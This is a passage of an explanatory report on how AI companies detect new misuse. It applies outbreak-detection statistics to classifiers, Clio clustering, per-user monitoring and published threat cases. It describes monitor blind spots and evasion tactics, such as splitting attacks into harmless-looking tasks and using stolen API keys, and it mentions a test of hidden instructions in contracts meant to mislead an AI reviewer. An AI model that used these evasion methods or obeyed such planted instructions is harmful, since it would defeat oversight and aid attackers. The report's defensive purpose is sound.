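The factor of 1.9 is also an average, and luck matters far more in any single outbreak. When Mastin and colleagues paired simulated outbreaks at random, the prevalence at which the portable test first found the disease ranged from about a twentieth of the prevalence at which visual inspection found it to 73 times as much. The formula implies that the worse method would still detect the disease at a lower prevalence about one time in three. A company that catches one misuse pattern early has therefore learned very little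 about whether its detector was worth buying.

An AI company faces a similar choice between a small classifier and a large language model that reads and judges each conversation. Suppose the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.5 and needs 14 days, because its developers must first collect examples and retrain it. The language model has a sensitivity of 0.8 and needs three days. If the pattern doubles weekly, it roughly triples during the extra 11 days the classifier needs. The language model is then worth using if it costs less than about 4.8 times as much per conversation as the classifier.

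The real difference in cost can be far larger. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes, small classifiers that run on the internal activations of Google's Gemini model and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a separate language model to judge the same text. At that ratio, the reviewing model in the example would have to recognise the pattern about 88 days before the classifier to justify its cost. For the price of 100 reviews by the reviewing model, a company could run the classifier on a million conversations. The formula gives a 95% bound of about 2 per million for the classifier and 5,000 per million for the reviewing model.

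But this comparison assumes that a company can always spend the money it saves on more samples. There are always more rhododendrons to inspect, but once a classifier runs on every conversation, there is nothing left to sample. The company may as well spend the rest of its budget on the slower, more careful reading that the rule seemed to reject. The rule also assumes that the classifier can eventually recognise the pattern. If its sensitivity to a new pattern is zero, its cost per find is infinite, so careful reading is the better choice at any price.

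### When most alarms are false

So far, we have assumed that the detector makes no false alarms. Suppose instead that a company screens a million conversations, ten of which show the pattern, with a classifier that has a sensitivity of 0.8 and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. It flags eight true cases and about 1,000 false ones, so its positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are true, is about 0.8%.

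If reviewers can check only 200 of the 1,008 flagged conversations each day, most of the true cases go unread. The effective sensitivity falls from 0.8 to 0.16, which by the formula delays detection by about 16 days for a pattern that doubles weekly.

A second detector can recover most of that time. Suppose it examines only the conversations the first detector flagged, has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 1%, and makes errors that are independent of the first detector's.

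| | True cases | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 10 | | |
| After the first stage | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| After the second stage | about 7 | 10 | 42% |

Reviewers now have 17 conversations to read instead of 1,008. The second stage misses some true cases, so overall sensitivity falls from 0.8 to 0.72, but this delays detection by only about one day. Any time conversations wait between the stages adds to that delay.

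*Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested a two-stage detector on legal contracts containing hidden instructions meant to mislead an AI reviewer. A small model, Claude Haiku, read every contract and passed the ones it flagged to the larger Claude Opus 4.8. Together they caught 90% of the attacks with no false positives, and Opus missed none of the attacks that Haiku had caught. Using Opus for every contract would have cost 6.5 times as much. When Haiku worked alone and flagged only contracts it was 95% confident about, it caught 84% of the attacks, with a false-positive rate of 0.53%.

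The Gemini probes instead classified the cases with very high or very low scores and sent the uncertain 8% to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the error bars were wide. Sending the uncertain cases, rather than only the positives, gives the language model a chance to catch cases that the probe would have narrowly missed.

This depends on the two stages making different mistakes. Suppose the classifier often mistakes crime fiction for fraud, and the second model is related to the first and has the same weakness. If the second model wrongly accepts 30% of the false alarms instead of 1%, reviewers get 300 harmless conversations along with the seven true cases. A company should therefore measure the second stage on conversations that the first has wrongly flagged, because a test on ordinary traffic would underestimate its error rate.

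Health agencies work with worse ratios. England's symptom-based monitoring service tests more than 12,000 series of counts every day, such as calls about fever in one region. *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service* (Lake, Colón-González and colleagues, 2019) reports that these tests produce about 100 alarms a day, of which one in a thousand leads to a public health alert. An analyst first scores each alarm on its size, whether it is a repeat, whether other data sources show the same rise and whether it goes against the national trend. A senior epidemiologist then looks at the few that seem serious. Of 67,505 alarms between August 2013 and October 2015, fewer than 600 have scores from this second stage.

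Lake and colleagues tried to predict the final decisions with machine learning. Their best method correctly identified only about half of the alarms that had led to alerts, and they concluded that specialists were still important. Similarly, alerts from *ESSENCE*, a US monitoring system, point a small staff to data that deserve a closer look. According to *Electronic Surveillance System for the Early Notification of Community-Based Epidemics (ESSENCE)*, successful users do not act on an alert alone.

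### Alarms on counts over time

Finding a first case is useful when the pattern is new. But a company will usually see familiar misuse at a low, steady rate, and then it needs to know when that rate is rising. Epidemiologists have two main kinds of rule for detecting a rise.

One method compares the latest count with past ones. The simplest version raises an alarm if today's count is more than three standard deviations above the average of the previous seven days. A growing pattern is harder to detect this way because it also raises that average. If a pattern doubles weekly, today's count is only about 1.5 times the average of the past seven days. Leaving a two-day gap between the seven-day baseline and today raises this to about 1.8, and the CDC has used a version with such a gap.

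More elaborate methods use several years of data. The one that England used for more than twenty years predicts each disease's count from similar weeks in the previous five years, giving less weight to past outbreaks. It raises an alarm when the count passes a threshold that ordinary variation should exceed only about once in 200 weeks. It ignores any disease with fewer than five cases in the past four weeks, so that one or two cases don't cause an alarm.

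The second kind of rule, the cumulative sum, comes from factory quality control. Each day it adds the difference between the actual and expected count to a running total, usually after subtracting a small allowance for chance, and it resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. Suppose a company expects ten cases a day and sees 14, 13, 15, 14 and 16. None of these would trigger a three-standard-deviation rule, which needs about 20. But with an allowance of 1.5, the running total is 2.5, 4, 7.5, 10 and then 14.5. If the alarm level is 12, the company gets an alarm on the fifth day.

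Cumulative sums detect small, persistent increases well, but their performance varies by place. *Using Laboratory-Based Surveillance Data for Prevention* (1997) tested one on US reports of *Salmonella*. It detected every known outbreak in some states but missed the only one in another. Specificity ranged from 64% to 100%.

Any of these rules can detect a pattern sooner if its users accept more false alarms. In *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues (2016) compared England's old method with two newer ones. To get realistic data with known outbreaks, they separated the outbreaks from the ordinary cases in twenty years of records, moved the outbreaks forward by a year and recombined the two. The old method raised false alarms in 1.63% of weeks, about twice as often as the newer ones, but it also detected slightly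 more outbreaks (57%, compared with 51% and 53%). It took 1.3 weeks on average to detect outbreaks lasting 11 weeks or more, while the newer ones took over 2.4.

Of the 2,304 diseases in the study, 1,345 never had five cases in any four-week period, so none of the three methods could have raised an alarm about them. A new misuse pattern would likewise have too few cases at first to raise an alarm. Counting rules are therefore mainly useful for patterns a company has already identified and that are common enough to count.

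AI companies will also rarely have five years of comparable data. Analysts in England had this problem during the COVID-19 pandemic, when testing and behaviour changed too fast for long baselines. *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* describes how they cut the baseline to eight weeks, adjusted for the number of tests, and ran the method daily for 316 local areas. A company could do much the same after a product launch, dividing its counts by total conversations.

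Small groups are harder to monitor. *Lean back and wait for the alarm?* found that a method like the English one detected six out of seven hospital outbreaks but raised too many false alarms to be practical.

### The cost of watching many groups

Splitting the data into small groups makes local changes easier to see, but every group needs its own test. A company that counts 20 kinds of misuse in 50 languages and five products has 5,000 counts to test each day. If each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the company gets about 50 false alarms a day.

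The choice of method affects both how early a pattern is found and how many false alarms are raised. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* (Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues, 2019) simulated 16 typical series of English health data. A method designed for daily counts typically detected outbreaks two to three days earlier than one that used weekly totals, but its specificity was 95.3%, compared with 98.1% for the weekly method. On 5,000 counts, those figures would mean about 235 false alarms a day instead of 95. Finding a pattern two or three days earlier is useful when it doubles weekly, but perhaps not useful enough to justify 140 extra investigations a day.

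The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Each of the 5,000 tests then has a false-alarm chance of two in a million, and the company should get one false alarm every 100 days. However, this slows detection. For a count that averages ten a day and varies only by chance, the alarm level rises from 19 to 29, so the new pattern must add about 19 cases instead of nine. Reaching that level takes roughly another week.

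A less strict approach is to control the false-discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. Suppose chance alone would produce 50 alarms at one threshold, and the company gets 60. Most are probably false. At a stricter threshold, chance would produce two and the company gets 20, so only about a tenth are likely to be false. Controlling this rate suits a team that can tolerate some wasted work. *Advances in spatiotemporal models for non-communicable disease surveillance* describes it as an alternative to the more conservative Bonferroni correction.

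A company can also wait for confirmation. *A Bayesian spatio‐temporal approach for real‐time detection of disease outbreaks* considers rules that sound an alarm only after several days in a row above the threshold. If false alarms on different days were independent, requiring two days would cut the 50 false alarms a day to one every two days and would delay detection by about a day. The reduction would be smaller in practice, because a public holiday or a news story can raise counts for several days.

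Combining several data sources can also reduce false alarms. *Using digital traces to build prospective and real-time county-level early warning systems* reports that, in US counties during the COVID-19 pandemic, a simple method produced 617 false alarms, while one that combined sources produced 110. For an AI company, a rise in flagged conversations in one language would be more convincing if new accounts or shared payment cards increased among users of that language at the same time.

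### Where the formula breaks down

The formula describes many people gradually taking up a method, and it works poorly when very few people do. Suppose one person has five harmful conversations a day for a week. A company that samples 1% of all conversations, with a detector sensitivity of 0.5, has only a 16% chance of finding any of them. That chance doesn't rise later, because the person stops before anyone copies the method. Health monitoring has the same weakness. In *Syndromic surveillance*, which draws on two decades of experience in England, Smith, Elliot and colleagues (2019) expect very few symptom-based systems to detect a small number of early cases after a chemical or biological release, especially if the patients have different symptoms.

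With few users, how early a pattern is found also depends on which conversations a detector with a sensitivity of 0.5 misses. If it has an even chance of flagging each conversation that contains the misuse, as the formula assumes, a persistent user will eventually be caught. But it might instead flag all such conversations from half the users and none from the other half, perhaps because the

second group uses slang or splits requests into harmless-looking parts. Larger samples would then not help find the users it misses.

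More sampling hardly helps when misuse appears in a burst. Suppose a company releases a new feature and, on the same day, the share of conversations showing some new misuse jumps from zero to 50 per million. A sample of 100,000 conversations already has a 92% chance of including at least one that the company's detector can recognise. The company could not have found the pattern at 8 per million, because the share jumped straight past that level. The three-day lag now determines how long the misuse continues.

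Long gaps between samples can also mislead. A company that reads 700,000 conversations every Monday has the same N/Δ as one that reads 100,000 a day, but a pattern that starts on Tuesday can almost double before anyone looks. Taylor's *Simple models for complicated epidemics* tested the simple rule against simulated plant epidemics and found it less accurate when inspections were far apart and a highly infectious pest spread mainly to its near neighbours. The rule worked best for pests that travelled long distances through fairly uniform landscapes. Misuse that stays within one private chat group may be more like the pest that spreads to near neighbours than the one that travels far.

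Sensitivity is the hardest number to know because a company normally measures it on misuse it has already found. A detector that catches half of all known frauds might catch only one in fifty cases of a new kind. In the original example, this would raise the 95% bound from 8 to 200 per million and delay detection by about a month. If the detector caught none, the formula would give no upper limit. Developers can roughly gauge this risk by leaving one known kind of misuse out of the training data and testing whether the detector still catches it, although a new kind may resemble the others less than the omitted one does.

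## How can a lab find misuse it has not defined in advance?

A company builds a classifier by collecting examples of a known kind of misuse and of harmless conversations, then training a model to tell them apart. If a new kind of fraud resembles the harmless examples more than the harmful ones, the classifier will miss it however often it occurs.

A classifier also scores each exchange separately, but Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues point out in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* that some harm exists only in the aggregate. A user who asks an AI system to click a button on a web page may be testing the page or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and any single click looks the same in both cases. Staff can't solve this by reading everything the classifier let through, because there is too much of it and most of it is private.

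A lab can sort conversations by what people are doing, without asking whether it is allowed, and then look for anything strange. Unlike a classifier, which detects misuse that someone has already described, this method gives people a chance to discover new kinds.

### How Clio sorts conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest public description of such a system, which Anthropic uses on conversations with its Claude models. In the earlier example of thirty accounts asking a chatbot to advertise flats that don't exist, Clio would process the conversations in six steps.

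1. **Sample.** Staff usually draw a random sample of conversations. They can also narrow it by having a small model answer a yes-or-no question about each one, such as whether it concerns US politics.
2. **Summarise.** A model states in at most two English sentences what the user wanted, leaving out names and other identifying details. Its instructions tell it to assume neither good nor bad faith. Clio also records facts such as the language and the number of turns.
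3. **Embed.** Another model converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers, an "embedding". Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a fake advertisement in Polish and one in Portuguese should end up close together.
4. **Cluster.** An algorithm called k-means starts with k points among the embeddings. It assigns each summary to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its summaries, and repeats until the groups settle. For a large sample, k can be many thousands.
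5. **Label.** A stronger model reads 50 summaries from a cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it, and writes a name of at most ten words that distinguishes the two. It then arranges the clusters under broader headings.
6. **Inspect.** Analysts browse the clusters, which they can colour by size, growth rate, language or safety score, and investigate any that look wrong. Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024) gives the example of a cluster about misleading campaign fundraising emails.

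Clustering can group the thirty conversations without anyone having defined rental fraud. But someone still has to notice the cluster, and one named "Write advertisements for rental flats" looks innocent. It might attract attention only if it grew suddenly or if most of its users had joined that week.

The counting rules for familiar misuse could help analysts notice such growth, although testing thousands of clusters would again produce many false alarms. Each new run of k-means also draws different boundaries, so the company would have to keep the old clusters and assign new conversations to them. Conversations that fitted none of the old clusters well would be worth reading for that reason alone.

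### How well the sorting works

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 conversations that a model had written on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about 18 harmful topics, accuracy was 84%. The researchers attribute the drop partly to overlapping topics and partly to Claude's reluctance to deal with harmful material, which also made the test conversations worse. The scores by language cover only the first, harmless set.

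Finding new misuse is harder than this test. Each topic made up about a twentieth of the harmless set, or nearly a thousand conversations, and Clio had the list of topics when it did the final sorting. A new pattern might appear in only a few conversations per million and would not be on any list. When Clio generated its own headings, they were mostly sensible but sometimes vague. For example, it put many questions about geopolitics under a heading that also covered fixing technical problems. Such a vague heading could easily hide a new kind of misuse.

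Staff also checked 200 real conversations by hand and found that 96% of the summaries were accurate. Most errors were in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests.

The method is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, including $45 for the summaries. At that rate, a service with ten million conversations a day could process them all for about $4,900 a day. The estimate assumes conversations of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments), whereas a single request to an AI agent can run to hundreds of thousands. Reading the results is a larger problem than the cost, because at the assumed 100 conversations per cluster, ten million conversations a day would produce 100,000 clusters a day.

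Those figures suggest roughly how common a pattern must be to get its own cluster. If it needs about 100 conversations in a sample of 100,000, its prevalence has to reach about 1,000 per million. In the earlier example, a detector that recognised half of all cases would probably have found the pattern before it passed 8 per million. If the pattern doubles weekly, clustering would find it about seven weeks later. Clustering is still much better than a classifier that cannot recognise the pattern at all.

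Clustering can reveal a rare pattern only where the pattern is locally common, so it works best when the lab chooses the right sentinel site. Suppose a pattern exists only in one language, which makes up 1% of traffic, and the company clusters 100,000 conversations in that language alone. The pattern then gets its own cluster once it reaches about 10 per million conversations across all traffic, because the sample contains about 100 examples of it.

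The true threshold could be higher or lower. Anthropic does not publish its values of k, because attackers could use them to work out how much coordinated activity would escape notice.

### What Clio caught

In one case, Clio revealed a large cluster of requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Investigators reviewed the accounts, concluded that someone was running them together to produce spam, and removed them. In another case, many accounts used the same complicated prompt for sexually explicit role-play. Clio also led investigators to accounts whose owners were reselling access to Claude. Simple text matching would have missed several of these because the wording varied.

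These were all familiar kinds of abuse, and the first two formed large clusters. They are good evidence that Clio can expose coordination, but not that it can find a new technique while only a few people are using it. Anthropic has also run Clio at launches and before elections to look for unforeseen harms.

For general research, Anthropic discards small clusters of conversations to protect privacy, but its safety team keeps them and can trace a cluster back to individual accounts. Authorised staff review the conversations before taking action.

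### Using clusters to find gaps in a classifier

Clio can also help a company find what its classifiers miss. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate 500,000 random conversations from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely concerning). They compared each cluster's average concern score with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged.

The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 across clusters. Where concern was high but flags were few, the classifiers were probably missing violations. They often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, although Anthropic's rules also forbade translating it. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about extreme sexual and violent novels, but only 31% in one about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. If every conversation in the role-play cluster broke the rules, the classifiers' sensitivity there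 was 0.31. That would delay detection of a pattern that doubles weekly by about five days, compared with a sensitivity of 0.5.

The classifiers were probably raising false alarms where concern was low but flags were common. They flagged requests for help with CVs, perhaps because CVs contain so much personal information, as well as programming questions related to security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

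This comparison assumes that the model's concern score is correct. The score agreed fairly well with human ratings of 200 conversations, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but half of those conversations came from traffic that Anthropic's existing tools had flagged. If both the classifier and the model rate a new kind of fraud as harmless, the comparison will not reveal the miss.

### What Clio cannot see, and what this means for sentinel sites

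Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot establish a user's intent, and that harm may be spread over requests to several models. Finding no misuse does not prove that there is none. They also say that Clio is not useful for rare behaviour, such as "a single example of extreme misuse".

Clio also did not support analysis by geography in 2024, so analysts could use a language as a sentinel site but not a country. They could pick out conversations in Swahili, for example, but not conversations from Kenya. If a fraud aimed at Kenyan pensioners was written in English, its conversations would have been scattered among English ones from everywhere else.

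Anthropic has since relaxed this limit, at least for economic research. Axios' *Anthropic data shows uneven AI adoption* (2025) reports that Anthropic ran Clio on about a million conversations from August 2025 and inferred users' locations from their IP addresses. *Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting patterns in more than 150 countries. OpenAI and Microsoft also publish national figures, and *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) uses Anthropic's figures for 114 countries, OpenAI's for 88 and Microsoft's for 106.

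Although these figures describe ordinary use, they show that large providers can sort their traffic by country. But a country with 0.05% of all use would contribute only 500 conversations to a random sample of a million, enough for about five clusters, so it too would need its own quota.

Clio also excludes customers with zero-retention agreements, whose conversations the provider does not store. The provider therefore cannot place a sentinel site among these customers, even if new misuse is likely to appear there. If most early users of a new feature are businesses with such agreements, monitoring early access will reveal little. Misuse can occur in business traffic too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes a case in which an attacker used a stolen business key for about three weeks.

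According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company began in 2026 to keep prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days by default, because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Eligible customers can still get zero retention for a limited time.

If a pattern doubles weekly, thirty days of stored conversations will contain roughly 95% of all the conversations that have ever shown it, because the pattern was about a twentieth as common a month ago. The missing 5% would include the first users' conversations, which could best show where the pattern came from.

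Both companies are also developing ways to monitor customers who don't want a provider to hold their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud account. It automatically analyses recent traffic there and sends any alerts to the customer, without requiring review by Anthropic staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar system that looks for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert, unless the customer shares more.

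These systems should improve detection among customers who were previously hard to monitor, but they seem much less suited to finding new kinds of misuse. Alerts can only use categories that someone has already defined. And if ten customers each get one puzzling alert, there may be no investigator who can compare all ten conversations and recognise a new pattern.

### Reading one user's conversations together

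Misuse by a single user may never form a cluster, so Anthropic looks for it with a method that Sumers and colleagues developed for a tool that lets Claude operate a computer. A model first reduces each exchange, which may include many screenshots, to a summary of a few hundred tokens. It then reads hundreds of one user's summaries together and reports what the user seems to be doing, citing the exchanges that support its conclusions. If the report looks worrying, staff read the cited exchanges and a random sample of others. In tests, human raters found 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to judge harm.

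The model has a list of known harms and instructions to flag anything else that is plainly harmful. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list did not cover. This is encouraging, but the case was easy because almost any capable model would recognise such purchases as alarming. The model might miss a less obvious harm, such as a fraud that exploits a new pension rule and looks like ordinary paperwork.

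This method and Clio can each catch misuse that the other misses. If thirty accounts each request one fake advertisement, their separate reports would look harmless, but Clio might group the requests. Clio would scatter one user's thirty different steps towards a single crime across its clusters, but a report on that user could bring them together.

### Investigating accounts

Human investigators can go further by following an account's activity over time and looking for linked accounts. OpenAI (2025) reported in February that linking accounts and behaviour had sometimes revealed previously unknown connections between apparently unrelated operations.

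*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) shows why a list of known techniques can miss new forms of misuse. The study covers 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking and compares their 13,873 recorded actions with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Every action fitted an existing category. But the most dangerous attacker stood out for using an AI agent to link the stages of an attack with little human direction, and the catalogue has no category for that. This attacker used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts, so ranking accounts by the number of techniques would have missed what was new.

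The study covers only accounts that Anthropic had already caught and knew a good deal about, so it cannot show how many others the company's investigators missed.

### From discovery to detection

Once investigators understand a new pattern of misuse, they can describe it in words and have a language model search stored conversations for it, without first collecting training examples. Anthropic did something similar for a known harm. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had a model check every human message from the affected period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

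A lab can then use the cases such a search finds to train a detector that takes less compute, such as a probe, which reads a model's internal activations. Probes need training examples, so although they are sometimes grouped with discovery methods, their main use is to watch all traffic for a pattern people have already found. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic expanded its probes in this way after their study.

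### Leads from outside

Some leads come from outside a company's own data. Virtualization Review (2025) reproduces a scam text message, written with ChatGPT, that happened to reach the phone of an OpenAI investigator. Investigators can work back from the harm to the conversation, which can expose misuse that looked ordinary to the provider. Victims, banks and other AI companies can also supply such leads. Outside leads matter because attackers seldom use only one platform and may use different AI models at different stages of an operation, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes. Even a perfect set of clusters at one company would then contain only part of the operation.

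## How did documented misuse cases come to light, and how long did they run?

OpenAI began publishing reports on the misuse it catches in early 2024, and Anthropic and Google have done the same since at least early 2025. These reports are the best public record of how new misuse comes to light. But the companies write them to warn defenders, so they often leave out the dates needed to measure how long detection took.

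The ten operations in the table come from five reports: Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic's September 2026 report, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). The operations illustrate different kinds of discovery and are not a random sample. Several involve Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer as well as write programs. Others involve an API, which lets outside software use a model. An API key, a kind of password, identifies each customer's software.

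| Operation | First known activity | Detected | Disclosed | What led to discovery | Language and place | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean malware group | October 22, 2024 | Same day | Anthropic, August 27, 2025 | Automatic check | Language not disclosed; North Korean group | Four new accounts |
| Data extortion | Not disclosed | June 2025 | Anthropic, August 27, 2025 | Investigators' ad hoc search | Apparently Russian; place not disclosed | Claude Code |
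| Campaign against Vietnam | Not disclosed (lasted nine months) | Not disclosed | Anthropic, August 27, 2025 | Investigators' ad hoc search | Chinese; targets in Vietnam | Not disclosed |
| Malware developer | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Anthropic, August 27, 2025 | Clio | Russian and English; place not disclosed | Chat, API and Claude Code |
| Autonomous espionage | Not disclosed | Mid-September 2025 | Anthropic, November 13, 2025 | Sustained activity triggered detection | Language not disclosed; Chinese state group | Claude Code |
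| "No Bell" propaganda | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | OpenAI, February 25, 2026 | Lead from Meta | English, some Russian; probably Russia, aimed at Africa | One ChatGPT account |
| Harassment campaigns linked to Chinese police | Mid-October 2025 (first dated request) | Not disclosed | OpenAI, February 25, 2026 | Not disclosed | Chinese; China | One ChatGPT account |
| Lone hacktivist | Spring 2026 | Not disclosed | Anthropic, September 2026 | Not disclosed | French; targets in Europe | Stolen customer keys |
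| Risky virus research | Not disclosed | May 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 | Classifier | Not disclosed | Reseller platform |
| AI-developed software exploit | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 11, 2026 | Google's analysis of criminals' programs | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; probably not Gemini |

The companies leave out the start date for seven of the ten operations, the detection date for six, the language for four and the trigger for detection for two. They give both dates for only one operation, in which a North Korean group created four accounts but did not get to misuse them. Anthropic's automatic checks banned two of the accounts on the day the group created them, and the group abandoned the other two without sending a prompt.

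Anthropic gives rough durations for two more cases. The hacktivist was active for a month and the campaign against Vietnam ran for nine months, so the campaign must have begun by late November 2024. The Chinese user's dated requests span about two weeks, but the user could have been active for much longer. An outsider can't work out how long any of the other cases ran before detection.

A ban does not always end the misuse either. After Anthropic blocked a request for help with the virus research in May 2026, it investigated the platform behind the request and banned all the associated accounts, but the platform's operator regained access within days.

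The delay before publication is easier to measure. It was about two months for the espionage campaign, two to three for the data extortion, about four for the virus research and ten for the North Korean accounts. These figures overstate the reporting lag, because companies tell some people privately first. Anthropic alerted affected organisations and authorities to the espionage campaign during its ten-day investigation. But a small AI company that wasn't alerted would have had to wait about two months to learn of it.

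### How the companies found them

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic explains at least briefly how all nine influence operations it describes (covert attempts to sway public opinion) were discovered. Internal investigations found five, internal detection systems found two, and outside tips led to the other two. But the internal investigations could have started in many ways, such as from a classifier's alert, a news story or a link to an account already under suspicion.

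The two tips concerned African countries. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner, alerted Anthropic to a propaganda network around a radio station in the Central African Republic. Most of the text looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist, so a classifier would have had few signs of misuse to detect. The other tip came from OpenAI, which had noticed that a previous offender had returned to its platform. Anthropic then found an account that was mass-producing political posts in Kenya. This partly answers the worry that misuse goes unnoticed when a user moves to another provider, but only where the two providers share information.

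Tips from social networks tend to come late in an operation. Anthropic notes that it can see propaganda while people are still writing it, whereas a social network usually sees it only once it is circulating. In the "No Bell" case, the user's text was already appearing on Facebook pages posing as African news outlets when Meta tipped off OpenAI. One page had gained about 3,000 followers before Meta removed it, and real news websites had also published some of the articles.

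None of the companies says that an operator's mistake first exposed any of these ten cases, but carelessness helped investigators once they were looking. Iranian propagandists repeatedly told Claude which institutions they worked for. Workers in a Cambodian scam network asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". The Chinese user had ChatGPT polish status reports about campaigns that mostly ran without ChatGPT. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another group whose work reports revealed how it tried to avoid exposure.

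Such paperwork may be a better place to look than the propaganda itself, because a progress report on a month of fake posts describes the whole operation, while a single political post can be innocent.

### The espionage campaign and the spread of its method

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to break into computer networks. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

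The group split its attacks into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate alone. A reviewer could therefore have read a large random sample of these requests without recognising an attack.

Anthropic reports that it eventually detected the group because the attack was sustained. At its peak, the group made thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than any person could type. The company does not say whether software or an employee first noticed the attack, or how long the group had been active by then. OpenAI's October 2025 report had similarly described studying patterns of behaviour instead of isolated interactions. To catch cases like this, a company needs to sample accounts over several days, not individual conversations.

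Anthropic regarded the campaign as a clear escalation from the data extortion it had found in June, in which people still directed the work closely. In September 2026, about ten months after disclosing the campaign, Anthropic reported that the same method had spread to every class of attacker it had investigated: state services, criminals and politically motivated individuals.

This is the clearest published example of a new misuse pattern becoming common, but a growth rate can't be calculated from it. Anthropic counts classes of attacker rather than individual attackers, so a single hacktivist is enough to add a class. Anthropic had also improved its detection of this kind of attack after the 2025 campaign, so it would have found more cases even if their number had stayed the same. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports the finding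 but relies on Anthropic's account.

It is unclear whether the attackers learned from each other. Anthropic found no connection between its cases. Some groups built their own systems, while others downloaded similar public software. Many attackers may have had the same idea once the models were good enough. If so, studying the first group closely would have shown investigators what kind of misuse to expect, but not where it would appear next.

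The later attackers could also move very quickly. One criminal group, trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Another took about three hours to get from one stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems. Even a detector with a one-day lag would be too late for that victim, but it could still protect the next one, which is usually the most that sentinel monitoring can do.

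### A month on stolen keys

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking, politically motivated hacker used Claude to attack European political parties, news organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. The hacker worked alone, using API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the hacker had got into at least 14 of them.

The stolen keys made the attacker hard to detect, because the account and payment records belonged to an innocent business and the attacker's requests were mixed in with the business's own.

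Suppose a company sends 50,000 requests a day in English and a thief adds 500 in French. The total rises by 1%, which no ordinary counting rule would flag. But French requests rise from zero to 500, which is easy to notice if the provider counts each customer's requests by language. This check would miss a thief who wrote in the customer's usual language, so the provider would also need to compare subjects, locations and times of day.

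Anthropic does not say what exposed the hacktivist. The customer might have noticed an unexpected bill, but a monthly bill would have arrived too late to shorten this campaign much. In the earlier case, the attacker used a stolen business key for about three weeks. These are only two cases, but both lasted for weeks even though the rightful owners had good reason to object.

### An exploit found outside the AI companies' records

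On May 11, 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that several criminals had planned to attack many organisations at once through a zero-day (a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about) in a popular system administration tool. Google found the flaw by analysing programs linked to the plan. It then worked with the maker to disclose the flaw, and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

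Google has high confidence that the criminals used an AI model to help find and exploit the flaw. Its evidence comes from the attack program, which contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Google doesn't believe the model was Gemini and doesn't name another. This was the first zero-day attack program that Google had identified as probably AI-developed.

Google made this discovery through its security work, not by reading conversations with its chatbot. The model's provider may never have noticed the misuse, and if the criminals used an open-weight model, no provider could have. Google doesn't say when the criminals started working on the flaw, when it made the discovery, or when the attack was planned to happen, so outsiders can't judge how close the criminals came to carrying it out.

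Outsiders can also discover misuse of a provider's model before the provider does. The security company ESET first identified PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that sends requests to Google's Gemini model. Google's later analysis found uses of the model that the first public reports had not mentioned.

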